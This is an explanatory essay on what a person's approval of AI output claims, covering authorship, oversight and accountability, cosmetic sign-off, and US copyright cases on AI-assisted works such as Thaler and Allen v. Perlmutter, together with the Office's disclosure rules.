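# When Human Review of AI Output Counts as Authorship or Oversight

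## What a human signature on AI output can claim

Human review of AI output means that a person reads, checks, edits or approves what an AI system produced before anyone relies on it. For example, a doctor confirms a machine-drafted summary of a patient's history, a programmer clicks "approve" on code that an AI agent wrote, or a consultant signs a report that began as chatbot output. Each leaves a mark of approval, called a signature here even when it is only a click, and other people treat the output differently because of it.

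People differ in what they think a signature on AI output gives them. The signer may be claiming authorship ("I made this"), oversight ("I checked this and could have stopped it") or accountability ("I answer for this"). Accountability means that if the output proves wrong, the signer must explain it, repair it and perhaps pay for it. Signatures rarely specify which of these claims is meant. That did little harm when the person who wrote a document had, almost by necessity, also read it. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) observes that in many practices, being an author brings recognition, credit and responsibility for the content all at once. A person can now acquire twenty pages of fluent text without writing or reading any of it, so having one of these no longer guarantees the others.

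### Three claims that come apart

Ordinary working life already separates producing something, checking it and answering for it. A speechwriter composes a speech but cannot stop the minister from delivering it, and the minister answers for it in parliament. A magazine's fact-checker writes none of an article but compares every sentence with its source and can hold the article back, while the editor handles any libel claim. A restaurant owner answers for bad oysters served on her evening off, though she neither opened nor tasted them. These arrangements rarely confuse people because they know which job each person holds.

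What a signature claims is less clear when the text is AI output. In a workplace survey, *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents (18.9%) described colleagues who sent unreviewed AI text and left the recipient to check it. Fourteen complained about text that came with a warning to verify it. One wrote, "It's as if they're subcontracting the work to ME!" A sender who adds that warning openly declines to claim oversight and leaves the recipient to guess about the other two claims.

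Authorship matters legally mainly through copyright, which gives authors exclusive rights over their original expression, such as copying and distributing it, once they have fixed it in a lasting form. Copyright does not cover ideas or facts, and according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *What is Copyright?*, a work must have a human author and at least a minimal degree of creativity. Registering a claim with that office is voluntary, but the owner of a US work must have registered it, or been refused registration, before suing to enforce those rights.

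A claim of oversight means that the signer looked at the work and was able to act on it. The rules for licensed engineers, who put a personal seal on their work, set out both requirements. In North Carolina, according to an ethics course from the state's transport department, NCDOT (2026), an engineer who certifies work must have the authority to review, change, reject or approve it, both in progress and when finished, and must be able to answer questions about it. The engineer also remains completely responsible for the work, however much the AI contributed, under the *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* from the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2025). ACEC, the trade body for US engineering firms, suggests in its *Artificial Intelligence Guidelines* (2024) that a qualified person validate AI output and, separately,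 that people add input of their own so that the deliverable is not purely a machine's product.

A single seal can imply all three claims when only some of them are justified. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, the ethics board of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) considered an "Engineer A" who used AI tools to draft a report on a contaminant and a set of groundwater plans. Engineer A checked the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles and adjusting some wording, but gave the plans only a cursory review. Engineer A sent both to the client, who found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features in the plans.

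The board held that sealing the plans was unethical. It accepted that Engineer A's checking had kept the report under the engineer's "direction and control", but faulted the engineer for uploading the client's data without permission and for missing citations. However, NSPE's own definition of "responsible charge", the standard for sealing documents, excludes people who review documents after preparation "without involvement in the design and development process". Engineer A had gathered the inputs and refined the prompts, which may be why the board accepted the report. The board did not say whether careful checking alone would have been enough. It was also inconsistent about crediting AI, finding in its discussion that AI had shaped the documents enough to warrant disclosure but in its conclusion that there was no duty to disclose.

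Authorship, checking and accountability don't always go together, though some writers would resist separating them. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) treats authorship as a position of accountability. It gives a stronger claim to authorship to an artist who decides what counts as good work, which outputs to keep and how they fit together, even if a machine does most of the execution. Journal editors lean the same way. The panel in *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026) asked whether the named authors understood the work, had verified it, had contributed something identifiable and could answer for every claim. There would be no need to demand all of these if they always occurred together. One panellist, Wang, explicitly distinguished contributing intellectually from being able to approve a submission and accept responsibility for it.

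Oversight is harder to separate from accountability. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) holds that only people who are able to check can bear responsibility. This is persuasive as a view about fairness but too strong as a description of who ends up being held accountable. Part of the problem is that "responsibility" has several meanings. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) distinguishes causal responsibility, role responsibility, legal liability and moral responsibility, and a person can have one of these without the rest. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a loan-servicing agent proposes freezing customers' accounts. One employee reviews three hundred proposals a day, which allows 96 seconds for each in an eight-hour day without a break. Although the employee approved the freezes, the company still answers for them under data protection law.

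Such mismatches also occur when nobody is trying to evade anything. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026) compares an academic referee who uses AI to polish an independent assessment of a paper with one who submits machine-generated objections and could not defend them if the paper's authors replied. The second referee is formally responsible for a judgment that nobody holds, which Ye calls an "unowned judgment". Journalists in Chinese newsrooms had the opposite problem. They might fully stand behind an article but still hide the AI help because colleagues could see it as laziness.

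### Four reviewers of one report

Suppose a housing charity asks an AI system for a twenty-page report on damp in rented homes, with a source for every claim, and sends the draft to four people. All four sign and return it.

- The non-reader approves it without opening the file.
- The stylist rewrites the prose from beginning to end and checks no facts.
- The checker compares every claim with its source, finds nothing to correct and changes nothing.
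- The reviser compares every claim with its source and rewrites the prose as well.

The non-reader and the checker return identical files, and the stylist and the reviser may return files that look equally polished. The finished document is therefore poor evidence of what any of the four did, and the signature adds nothing until somebody asks which claim it was meant to support.

### Cosmetic sign-off and responsibility laundering

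Cosmetic sign-off is approval that the reviewer would have given whatever the output contained, even an invented source or a wrong total. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) quantifies a similar idea with a model called ResQu, which measures how much a human operator uniquely contributes to the outcome. An operator who always follows the system's alerts makes no unique contribution, so their causal responsibility under the model is zero.

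In two of the paper's scenarios, the operators' best option was always to comply. Senior managers still saw them as much more responsible than they were according to the model. A sign-off can therefore be cosmetic without the reviewer being lazy. The employer may have left no time for a real review, or the machine may be better at the task than the person.

The approval record can't show whether a reviewer exercised judgment. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) point out in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that when reviewers pass most outputs unchanged, the model may be strong or the review may be a formality. They use "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer is present but has no practical capacity for independent judgment because they lack time, expertise, evidence or authority. That term describes the arrangement, whereas cosmetic sign-off describes the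 approval itself and can happen even when the reviewer has ample time and every source.

Responsibility laundering means using a reviewer's approval to shift blame away from those who chose, built or profit from the system. It is a form of what *No One to Blame* (2026) calls accountability displacement, in which companies use terms of service and design choices to redirect blame to users or to the AI system. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) discusses a related practice, "agency laundering", in which designers blame the algorithm rather than a person who approved its output.

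Cosmetic signing and responsibility laundering often occur together, but neither requires the other. An office manager who approves an AI-written lunch menu without reading it has signed cosmetically, but no one will use that signature to avoid blame. And an employer can launder responsibility through a conscientious reviewer who was given far too much to review and still caught nine errors out of ten, by blaming that reviewer when the tenth causes harm.

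### Approving each output and monitoring a system

The reviewer discussed so far checks a single document, but much human oversight of AI is very different. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on accountability for language models, separates human-in-the-loop review, where a person checks each output before it is used, from human-on-the-loop monitoring, where a person supervises the system's overall behavior. A pharmacist who checks every prescription before it leaves the counter is in the loop. A lifeguard is on the loop because she watches the whole pool and can intervene, but doesn't approve each stroke.

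The pharmacist can say that she checked a particular prescription and could have stopped it. The lifeguard can truthfully say only that she was watching, would probably have noticed trouble, and could have acted in time. Both are claims of oversight, but evidence for one does little to support the other. A monitor who signs a particular output is claiming more than monitoring can support, unless that output also got a separate review.

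Both roles depend on what Chaturvedi and colleagues call override authority, the formal right to refuse, modify or replace an output. That right alone gives little control. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control, since the person also has to notice the problem. In many systems, software also decides which outputs a human sees, and *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, points out that competent reviewers are of limited use if the wrong cases reach them.

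The arrangements also differ in when the human acts. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, distinguish trivial monitoring, a single human action at the end of the process, and close interaction between person and machine throughout. Close interaction may not be review at all. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarises repository research which found that people involved with AI-written code were often steering the agent rather than independently examining what it had submitted.

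### Why the question matters now

Lawmakers, professional bodies and AI developers all present human review as a safeguard. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. After a delay in 2026, those rules will apply to a list of high-risk uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI embedded in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline updated in October 2026. A California proposal would require human approval before AI acts on critical infrastructure. According to an essay in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, such laws require a human to be present but merely presume that the human can oversee anything. Zhu and Cai note that developers of systems that operate a computer's screen and keyboard have reported large gains but still acknowledge the need for human oversight. Programmers in *Quo Vadis,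 Code Review?* (2025) expected people to keep reviewing AI-written code, partly because someone has to be legally answerable for it.

Meanwhile, people can no longer keep up with the volume of output to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had announced a target of doubling output with AI. The study measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they join the main program. By April 2026, ten months after the announcement, output per developer had nearly doubled, and about 90% of pull requests carried the company's AI label. Each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests as before, automated tools reviewed more of them than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved them without comment.

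Public code shows a similar pattern. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular repositories and found no recorded review for 61% of them. Another 7,625 were reviewed only by other AI agents, which leaves about one in six with any recorded human review, though some maintainers may have looked at the code without leaving a record. Better models do not automatically fix this. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency that halves its error rate but receives three times as many applications. Its harmful approvals still rise by half (3 × ½ = 1.5).

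Large firms have put their names to reports that nobody seems to have checked properly. KPMG withdrew a report on the virtues of AI that appeared to contain numerous hallucinations, or material made up by a model, according to The Irish Times' *KPMG the latest firm to be caught out using AI* (2026). Two months later, TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations* described fabricated citations and fake footnotes in several PwC reports. The damage from thin review can be harder to see. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the rate at which developers had to undo merged changes stayed flat, which might mean that the lost scrutiny had been catching little, or that the harm takes longer than ten months to appear.

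## When prompting, choosing or editing makes a person an author in US law

Anyone can name themselves as the author on a US copyright application, so an examiner at the Copyright Office has to decide whether the claim is valid. If the applicant used AI, the examiner needs to know whether the work has a human author, whether that person or the machine turned the idea into words or images, and which parts of the work the person made. The Office has registered thousands of works created using AI, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), its main brief in a lawsuit over a prize-winning picture. Those registrations cover only what the human contributed.

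### Is there a human author?

US courts have ruled on the simplest case, in which no human claims to be the author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register a picture made by his program, the Creativity Machine, which he titled "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". He named the program as the sole author and himself as the owner, and described the picture as "created autonomously by machine". The Copyright Office refused to register it, and the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* (2025) reports that the court held that the Copyright Act requires a human being to author a work "in the first instance".

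The judges based this result mostly on the text of the statute. Copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, some rights pass to a widow, widower or children, and applicants must state the author's nationality or domicile. These provisions make little sense if the author is a program. Other appeals courts had already denied copyright in a wildflower garden and refused to let a monkey sue under the Copyright Act.

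Thaler's lawyers replied that US law has accepted non-human authors, such as corporations, for more than a century, according to their website, the Artificial Inventor Project. But a company counts as the author only of work that people made for it, which weakens the argument. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal, which left the ruling in place without endorsing it.

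The ruling settles very few real applications, since hardly anyone names a program as the author. Thaler had also argued that he was the author because he had made and used the machine, but the court refused to consider this argument because he had waived it before the Office. The judges also left for another case the "line-drawing disagreements" over how much an AI system may contribute to a work that a person claims to have written.

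### Who turned the idea into fixed expression?

Copyright does not cover ideas, so an applicant with an idea for a painting has nothing to register until somebody paints it. The examiner therefore has to work out who turned the idea into the finished work. Most of the law on this question comes from three Supreme Court decisions.

In *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), a lithography company that had copied Napoleon Sarony's photograph of Oscar Wilde argued that a photograph has no author because a machine makes it. The Court held that Sarony was the author because he had determined how the scene looked: he posed Wilde, arranged the costume, draperies, light and shade, and drew out the expression on Wilde's face.

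*Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991) concerned a publisher that had copied listings from a telephone directory. The Court held that an author must create the work independently and with at least minimal creativity. An alphabetical list of names and numbers failed even this very low standard. The Court also rejected the "sweat of the brow" doctrine, under which hard work alone could earn copyright, and limited protection to the parts of a work that originate with the author.

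The third case, *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* (1989), or *CCNV*, was a dispute between an advocacy group for homeless people and the sculptor it had commissioned. The Court said that an author is generally the person who "translates an idea into a fixed, tangible expression".

Lower courts have applied this description to people who get others to do the work. In *S.O.S. v. Payday*, a woman told programmers what her company's software should do and how it should sort data, and the court held that she was not an author of the code. In *M.G.B. Homes v. Ameron Homes*, a builder gave a drafting firm a thumbnail sketch of the floor plan he wanted and later approved the finished drawings, but he was not an author of the drawings either. But in *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce*, a man who had assembled a set of maps and directed a printing firm "in specific detail"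 could be the author of the combined map, because the printer only had to transcribe what he had already decided.

An author can therefore delegate the manual work but not the decisions about what the result looks like. Most arguments about AI and authorship are about whether a generative model is more like Andrien's printer or the builder's drafting firm.

Jane Ginsburg and Luke Ali Budiardjo turned these cases into a general theory in *Authors and Machines* (2019). They argue that an author must both conceive a work and execute it, though other people or a machine can carry out the execution if they faithfully follow the author's plan. They regard even advanced machines as agents of the people who design or use them, so they think we should ask whether any of the humans involved did enough to be an author, not whether a computer can be one. Sometimes neither the designer nor the user did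 enough, and the output is "authorless".

The Copyright Office uses nearly the same pair of ideas. In 1965 its head, the Register of Copyrights, distinguished work in which the computer is merely "an assisting instrument" from work in which the elements of authorship were "conceived and executed not by man but by a machine". Jason Allen, the artist behind the prize-winning picture, reads the second phrase to mean that a work is the machine's only if the machine both conceived and executed it, so a human who did either one is the author. The government requires the human to have done both.

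The Register's sentence doesn't settle which reading is right, because it describes two extremes and does not cover the middle, where a person imagines a scene and a machine determines what it looks like. But *CCNV* favours the government here, since under its definition even a very vivid idea is not enough for authorship until someone gives it a form.

### Prompts

A prompt is the instruction a user types into a generative model. In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025), the U.S. Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone do not give a user enough control to be the author of the output, at least with the technology then generally available. The Office published the report after receiving more than 10,000 public comments, about half of them on this subject.

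The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* describes a demonstration in the report. The Office asked an image generator for a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe, and added instructions about lighting and style. The picture contained the requested elements, but the Office had not specified the cat's breed, colouring, size, pose or facial expression, or the clothes under the robe. The picture also included a human hand that the Office had not requested.

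The government's brief in Allen's case has more examples, all from Midjourney, the image generator he used. One user asked for a white bunny with low ears and got several with high ears and one with an ear missing. The prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve green owl-shaped jugs that differed in shape, shade and eye colour. According to Midjourney's instructions, a request for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake.

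These examples show two problems. The rabbit's ears and the cake are failures to follow instructions, so they become weaker evidence as models improve. The jugs are better evidence, because even a model that followed instructions perfectly would have to supply nearly everything about a jug that the user described in three words. A longer prompt leaves less for the model to supply, and the Office accepts that this could matter. It said "a different conclusion may be called for" if users could one day control the expression closely through prompts, without the system filling in the gaps. *(Hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026) points out that neither the Office nor the courts have said how much control would be enough.

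A long prompt can also be a creative text. Allen says an examiner raised the possibility of registering his prompts by themselves. That would have protected his wording, but anyone could still have used the picture.

Many users revise their prompts repeatedly after seeing the results, sometimes for days. The US Copyright Office says this gives them no stronger claim to authorship. The National Law Review quotes the Office's explanation that these users are "re-rolling" the dice, which gives them more outputs to choose from but no more control over how the system makes each one.

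### Choosing one output, or arranging many

Authorship by adoption is the claim that choosing or approving a finished output makes a person its author. The US Copyright Office rejected it as a basis for copyright in prompted output, even though picking the best of many images can feel creative and may take taste.

The government compares the user to an art collector who gives a painter general directions and rejects several attempts before accepting one. The painter is still the author, even if the collector has excellent judgment. Allen concedes that picking a shell on a beach may not make a person its owner.

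A person who selects and arranges AI output can be the author of that selection and arrangement. Kristina Kashtanova used Midjourney to generate the pictures for the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, and described entering "hundreds or thousands of descriptive prompts". The US Copyright Office had already registered the book when it learned how Kashtanova had made the images. It replaced the registration with a narrower one, which covered the text and the way Kashtanova had selected the images and arranged them with the text, but not the images themselves. A stranger who reprinted whole pages would be copying Kashtanova's expression, but one who copied a single Midjourney picture probably would not.

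Choosing fifty pictures and putting them in order can make someone an author because it creates something new. Kashtanova made a sequence with its own pace and emphasis, and the protected expression is in that sequence. Picking one image out of a grid does not make someone an author, because the image was already complete and picking it creates nothing new.

A person can also make an arrangement inside a single picture. Kent Keirsey, who runs the AI image company Invoke, generated a base image for "A Single Piece of American Cheese" and then used inpainting about 35 times, each time marking a region for the software to fill with new material. The Office first refused the application but registered the work in January 2025 for the selection, coordination and arrangement of AI-generated material. Like someone making a collage from magazine cuttings, Keirsey had decided what went where but had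 not drawn the individual pieces, and the registration does not cover them separately.

### Edits, and human work that stays visible

Editing is a more familiar basis for claiming authorship. Under the Office's guidance, quoted in *Understanding the Copyrightability of AI* (Sookman, 2025), a human may "modify material originally generated by AI technology to such a degree" that the changes themselves qualify for copyright. The editor then owns the changes, but the unedited parts of the AI output remain unprotected.

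Under this rule, the stylist who rewrote the prose of the housing charity's damp report has a good claim to the new wording, but the checker who changed nothing has no claim to authorship. The checker would still have no claim after correcting three wrong dates, because dates are facts.

A person may also contribute before the AI system generates anything. For an image called *Rose Enigma*, Kashtanova made a drawing by hand and gave it to an AI system with text prompts. The output was far more realistic than the drawing, but the drawing was recognisable in it. The Office pointed to the outline of the mask, the position of the nose, mouth and cheekbones, the arrangement of the stems and rosebuds, and the placement of four leaves. It registered those elements after Kashtanova gave up any claim to the realistic, three-dimensional rendering and the background lighting.

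According to the Copyright Alliance, the Copyright Office accepted that people who start from their own work "may have a greater claim to authorship", because the range of likely outputs is narrower than with prompts alone. If that work is a drawing, an examiner can also compare it with the output to see what survived, which she can't do with a text prompt.

### Allen v. Perlmutter

Jason Allen's case tests almost all of this. In *Plaintiff’s Complaint and Request for Declaratory Relief and Demand for Jury Trial* (Allen, 2024), he says he began with a mental image of women in Victorian dresses and space helmets, performing opera on a grand stage. He typed a description into Midjourney, which returned four images. He then checked which parts of the description Midjourney had followed, reworded the description and tried again. He entered prompts at least 624 times.

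Allen estimates that generating and reviewing the images took 114.4 hours, assuming each set took one minute to generate and ten minutes to study. That excludes the time spent writing prompts. He then enlarged an image he liked, corrected flaws and adjusted details in Photoshop, and enlarged it again with Gigapixel AI. The result, *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, won a prize at the Colorado State Fair.

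Allen applied for registration in September 2022, named himself as the only author and didn't mention AI. But the prize had made the picture famous, and the examiner learned that he had used Midjourney and asked for the prompts. Allen described them in general terms but refused to give the wording, saying that revealing it would be like explaining a magic trick.

The examiner agreed that Allen had added creative work after Midjourney had finished, and offered to consider registering the image if he disclaimed the AI-generated material. Allen refused to limit his claim, so the Office refused the application in December 2022. It rejected two requests for reconsideration in 2023. In its final decision, the Office was slightly less favorable toward the Photoshop edits, saying that Allen could file a new application and explain why they were creative enough.

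Allen sued in Colorado in September 2024. He wants copyright in the whole image so that he can act against people who copy it. He says that someone was selling unauthorised reproductions on Etsy and that an artist in Australia had copied the entire image into another work. The artist said this wasn't theft because Allen had never owned the rights. A registration limited to the Photoshop edits would do little against such copying if most of what people wanted came from Midjourney.

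### Allen's case and the government's reply

Allen's legal team argues first that the law requires little creativity. In *Feist* the Court said that "even a slight amount will suffice", and Allen made hundreds of decisions about genre, tone, colour, style and realism. According to IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025), his lawyers also argue in his motion for summary judgment, a request to decide the case without a trial, that a picture that won a state art competition cannot be called "garden variety". Edward Lee, a law professor who filed a supporting brief, also thinks the Office's test departs from the statute and from Supreme Court precedent.

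This originality-based criticism is a strong objection to any demand that AI users show unusual skill or vision. The government, however, says it never doubted that the picture was creative, only that the creativity was Allen's. *Feist* requires a work both to show a spark of creativity and to originate with the person who claims it. The low bar applies only to the first requirement, so neither meeting it nor winning a prize at a state fair settles who made the work.

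Allen's best comparison is to photography. In 1884, sceptics thought a photograph was the work of a machine, but the Supreme Court looked at what the photographer, Sarony, had decided and found that he was its author. Allen says he did the same thing as Sarony, using words instead of draperies and lamps. The government agrees that an author can use a machine and need not physically make the work. But it argues that Sarony arranged the actual scene in front of the lens, whereas Allen described a kind of scene and let Midjourney arrange it. In his correspondence with the Office, Allen had not claimed to have specified the number of people, the particular dresses or where the light came from.

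Allen goes further in his complaint, where he says he gave "exact specifications" and arranged the elements himself. This might have helped him if he had shown the Office his prompts, but a court reviewing an agency's decision normally considers only the material the agency had.

Allen also points to the role of luck in other art. A photographer may take hundreds of shots and keep one that is good because a bird happened to fly past, and she still owns the copyright. Jackson Pollock did not plan where every drop of paint would land. According to *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler*, Allen argues in his motion that courts have never denied photographers copyright for lacking "sufficient control" over their results, so the Office has no basis for demanding it of him.

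The Copyright Office accepts that randomness does not rule out authorship. It says that Pollock and the wildlife photographer still determined most of what was in the finished work, and that authorship depends on the degree of control rather than on whether the result was predictable. It argues that Midjourney's randomness affects everything, including the subject, composition, lighting and colours.

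Allen bases his argument for adoption on *Alfred Bell v. Catalda Fine Arts* (1951), a case about mezzotint engravings of old paintings that were no longer under copyright. The appeals court held that the engravings were different enough from the paintings to have their own copyrights. It added that an engraver's bad eyesight, or a jolt caused by a clap of thunder, might produce an unintended variation, and that the engraver "may adopt it as his and copyright it". Allen argues that he should be able to adopt AI output in the same way.

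The government answers that the thunderclap passage is dictum, a remark that wasn't necessary to decide the case, so later courts are free to ignore it. It also answers that the engraver was adopting a mark his own hand had made. Someone who instead approves another person's drawing, as the builder did in *M.G.B. Homes*, does not become its author by approving it.

The second answer is persuasive but incomplete. The slip is the engraver's because it happened in the course of his own engraving, even though he had no control over his hand when the thunder startled him. Allen can reply that Midjourney's unexpected results came in the course of his own prompting. That reply works only if running an image generator is more like engraving than like commissioning an engraver, which is what the two sides were already arguing about.

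### Does the control test hold up?

The Office's position on effort is well supported. Under *Feist*, 114 hours of work cannot create a copyright, and a snapshot does not lose its copyright because it took a hundredth of a second. Effort could still be evidence of, say, careful steering, but the 624 attempts fit the government's account at least as well. Allen compares himself to a film director and notes that the record for takes of one scene with dialogue is 148. He says a director whose cameraman needed 624 takes would replace the cameraman for incompetence or refusal to understand. The comparison makes Allen look patient, but a director with such a cameraman is not in control of the film.

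The dice metaphor is less fair to Allen, because someone who re-rolls dice learns nothing that helps with the next throw. Allen says he noted what each word did, and what happened when he moved it, and used what he learned to write the next prompt. This gave him at least some influence over the results. The government writes that nothing in the record suggests the first 623 prompts influenced how Midjourney processed the last one. That may be true, but the earlier prompts clearly influenced how Allen wrote it.

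His control was still limited because he could only accept or reject each picture as a whole. If he liked the stage but disliked the helmets, he could not change just the helmets. He could ask for new images with more emphasis on helmets, but the stage might not reappear.

A long process can put very little of a person's judgment into the result if the choices don't build on each other. At four images a round, 624 rounds produce 2,496 images. If every round starts afresh, choosing the best image conveys no more than the answers to about twelve yes-or-no questions, since halving 2,496 twelve times leaves less than one. If each new set of four grows out of the image chosen in the previous round, every choice is worth two such answers and all of them affect the final image, for a total of 1,248 answers. The count doesn't measure how creative the choices were.

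Allen's process was mostly of the first kind, with a little of the second. He used Midjourney's "variations" feature, which produced four new images similar in style and composition to one he had picked. The government describes that feature in its account of the facts, but elsewhere writes as if he could only accept an image or start again.

Photographers are plainly not held to the same standard at registration. An examiner does not ask a tourist how far she controlled the exposure that her phone set automatically, or whether she noticed a dog in the corner of the picture. The question of control comes up later, when photographers sue. In *Harney v. Sony Pictures Television*, a photographer objected to a restaged version of his picture of a man carrying his daughter on his shoulders. The court found that his copyright did not cover the piggyback pose, the pair's clothes, or the church and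 blue sky behind them. The government cites the case to show that photographers own only what they contributed.

That answer is fair as far as it goes, but it leaves an important practical difference. A photographer with thin rights can still stop someone from printing her photograph on T-shirts, because she has rights in the exact image, while Allen can't do the same with the image Midjourney gave him. The best defence of this difference is that even a careless photographer sets the viewpoint and framing of the whole picture by where she stands, where she points the camera and when she presses the button. A short prompt sets neither, but a long and precise one might, and the distinction would then begin to look arbitrary.

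Tools have also changed since Allen made his picture in 2022. In a footnote, the U.S. Copyright Office concedes that his case does not concern newer models, released from early 2025, that let users edit an image step by step in plain English. With such a model, Allen could have kept the stage and replaced only the helmets, then moved the window and lengthened a dress. Each instruction might still be a bare idea, and the model would still determine what a helmet looks like. But the person would be settling parts of the picture one at a time and keeping the parts already settled, which is close to what Keirsey did with his slice of cheese. Even a complete victory for the government would therefore do little to settle whether a person who works this way is an author.

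### No ruling yet

Both sides have asked Judge William J. Martinez to decide the case from the written filings. Allen filed his last reply on 27 February 2026, and the law firm McBrayer's *Generative AI, Human Inputs, and Copyright Protection* predicted a decision in the second or third quarter of the year. Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) reported that the case was still pending in late May. No ruling had appeared by early December.

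The court may not decide whether a fuller set of prompts could ever make someone an author. Judges interpret statutes for themselves but defer to an agency's findings of fact, and one fact here is that Allen withheld his prompts. The court could therefore find only that the Office acted reasonably on what he had shown it. Even if Allen wins, he may not get his certificate. The government argues that a court in this kind of case cannot order a registration and can only send the application back to the Office for reconsideration.

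## What records prove a human contribution

A person can register a US copyright without proving that she made the work. The Copyright Office examines about half a million applications a year and, according to its brief against Jason Allen, relies on what applicants write in the form and in later correspondence. Evidence of how the work was made usually matters later, when an examiner becomes suspicious or when the owner sues someone who then challenges the registration. By 2025, copyright specialists were holding panels on what that evidence should be, including *My Own Three Hands* (Gates, Backman and colleagues, 2025).

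### What an applicant must disclose

In March 2023 the US Copyright Office told applicants to disclose AI-generated material whenever a work contains more than a trivial ("de minimis") amount of it. According to Guan's *Reconstructing Originality in Human–AI Collaboration under US Copyright Law*, the applicant briefly describes the human contribution in the application's "Author Created" field. In the "Material Excluded" field, she enters a disclaimer, which gives up any claim to the AI-generated part. She must not list the AI system as an author. The stylist who rewrote the housing charity's damp report might enter "revisions to text" in the first field and "text generated by artificial intelligence" in the second.

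Officials explained at a 2023 webinar that AI material exceeds the threshold if it would be copyrightable if a human had made it. A title or comma suggested by a chatbot falls below the threshold, while a page of AI-drafted prose is well above it.

The disclaimer can be brief and general. The Office asks for the same kind of entry when a work includes public-domain text or another person's drawings. The applicant does not have to identify which sentences came from the AI system, so someone reading the certificate can tell that some of the text may be free to copy, but not which parts.

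Few applicants seem to make these disclosures. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Letter on AI and Copyright Initiative Update* (2024), the Office had registered "well over 100" works with AI material by February 2024. By January 2026, it had registered thousands. Even ten thousand would be less than 1% of the applications it received in the nearly three years after it issued the rule. Many applicants have nothing to disclose, but others probably use AI and don't disclose it. PC Gamer's *AI-generated images still can't be copyrighted* says the system runs "more or less on the honor system" because it is hard to prove that an image came from AI.

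Publicity revealed that both Allen and Kashtanova had used AI. Kashtanova had openly discussed using Midjourney for *Zarya of the Dawn*, according to the legal news site JD Supra. An examiner is much less likely to find out about AI use by an obscure applicant who doesn't mention it. The duty to disclose also covers existing registrations, as the law firm Finnegan notes, so owners should correct old applications that left out AI material.

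### False and incomplete claims

The Copyright Office can cancel a registration on its own initiative. When it cancelled the one for *Zarya*, it gave the narrower replacement the same effective date (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026, *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*). The Office "generally will not entertain" cancellation requests from anyone but the named claimant, according to wording quoted on the legal site Mondaq, so a competitor who spots a false claim has to go to court and persuade a judge to disregard the certificate. US courts can cancel invalid patents and trademark registrations but not invalid copyright registrations, a gap that Lauriat and Brauneis, in *Cancelling Copyrights*, want fixed.

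Under section 411(b) of the Copyright Act, a registration that contains wrong information still supports a lawsuit unless the applicant knew the information was wrong and the Copyright Office would have refused registration had it known the truth. Anyone who knowingly makes a false statement about a material fact in an application also commits an offence and can be fined up to $2,500.

In *Unicolors v. H&M* (2022), the Supreme Court held that a mistake about the law can excuse an error in a copyright application, just as a mistake about the facts can. Unicolors, which designs fabrics, had registered 31 designs in a single application, although it had not published them all together as the rules required. It won a copyright suit against H&M, which then argued that this error made the registration invalid. The Court added that judges need not believe every applicant who claims not to have known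 the law, and that wilful blindness may count as knowledge.

This protects many people who misunderstood the rules on AI. An artist who didn't mention Midjourney in a 2022 application, before the guidance existed, could plausibly say she thought her prompts made her the author, but someone who read the guidance in 2026 and still left it out would struggle to make the same claim.

If a party alleges a knowing falsehood in a copyright application, the judge must ask the head of the Copyright Office whether the Office would have refused registration had it known the truth. For example, the developer of the mobile game Melon Sandbox alleged that another company had registered 22 pieces of the game's artwork without owning them and had used the registrations to extract licensing fees. In June 2025, the court sent the Office eight statements and asked whether any would have changed its decision.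 The U.S. Copyright Office (2025) replied three months later that it would have refused all 22 registrations if the company had owned none of the artwork on the day it applied. It considered the alleged fee collection irrelevant to registration.

That referral does not seem to have involved AI, and neither does the next one to produce a published answer. That answer, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Response of the Register of Copyrights to Request* (2026), concerned a builder's brochure. As of early December 2026, no US court appears to have invalidated a registration over undisclosed AI material.

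The closest reported case involves a photographer who probably used no AI. Nick Vedros sued a puppy seller for infringing the copyright in his photograph of a dog and a cat. According to Reed Smith's *This is not the defense you're looking for*, the judge rejected the idea that a work should lose its copyright because AI could have produced something similar. A defendant who challenges a registration over AI use has to show that the owner actually used AI.

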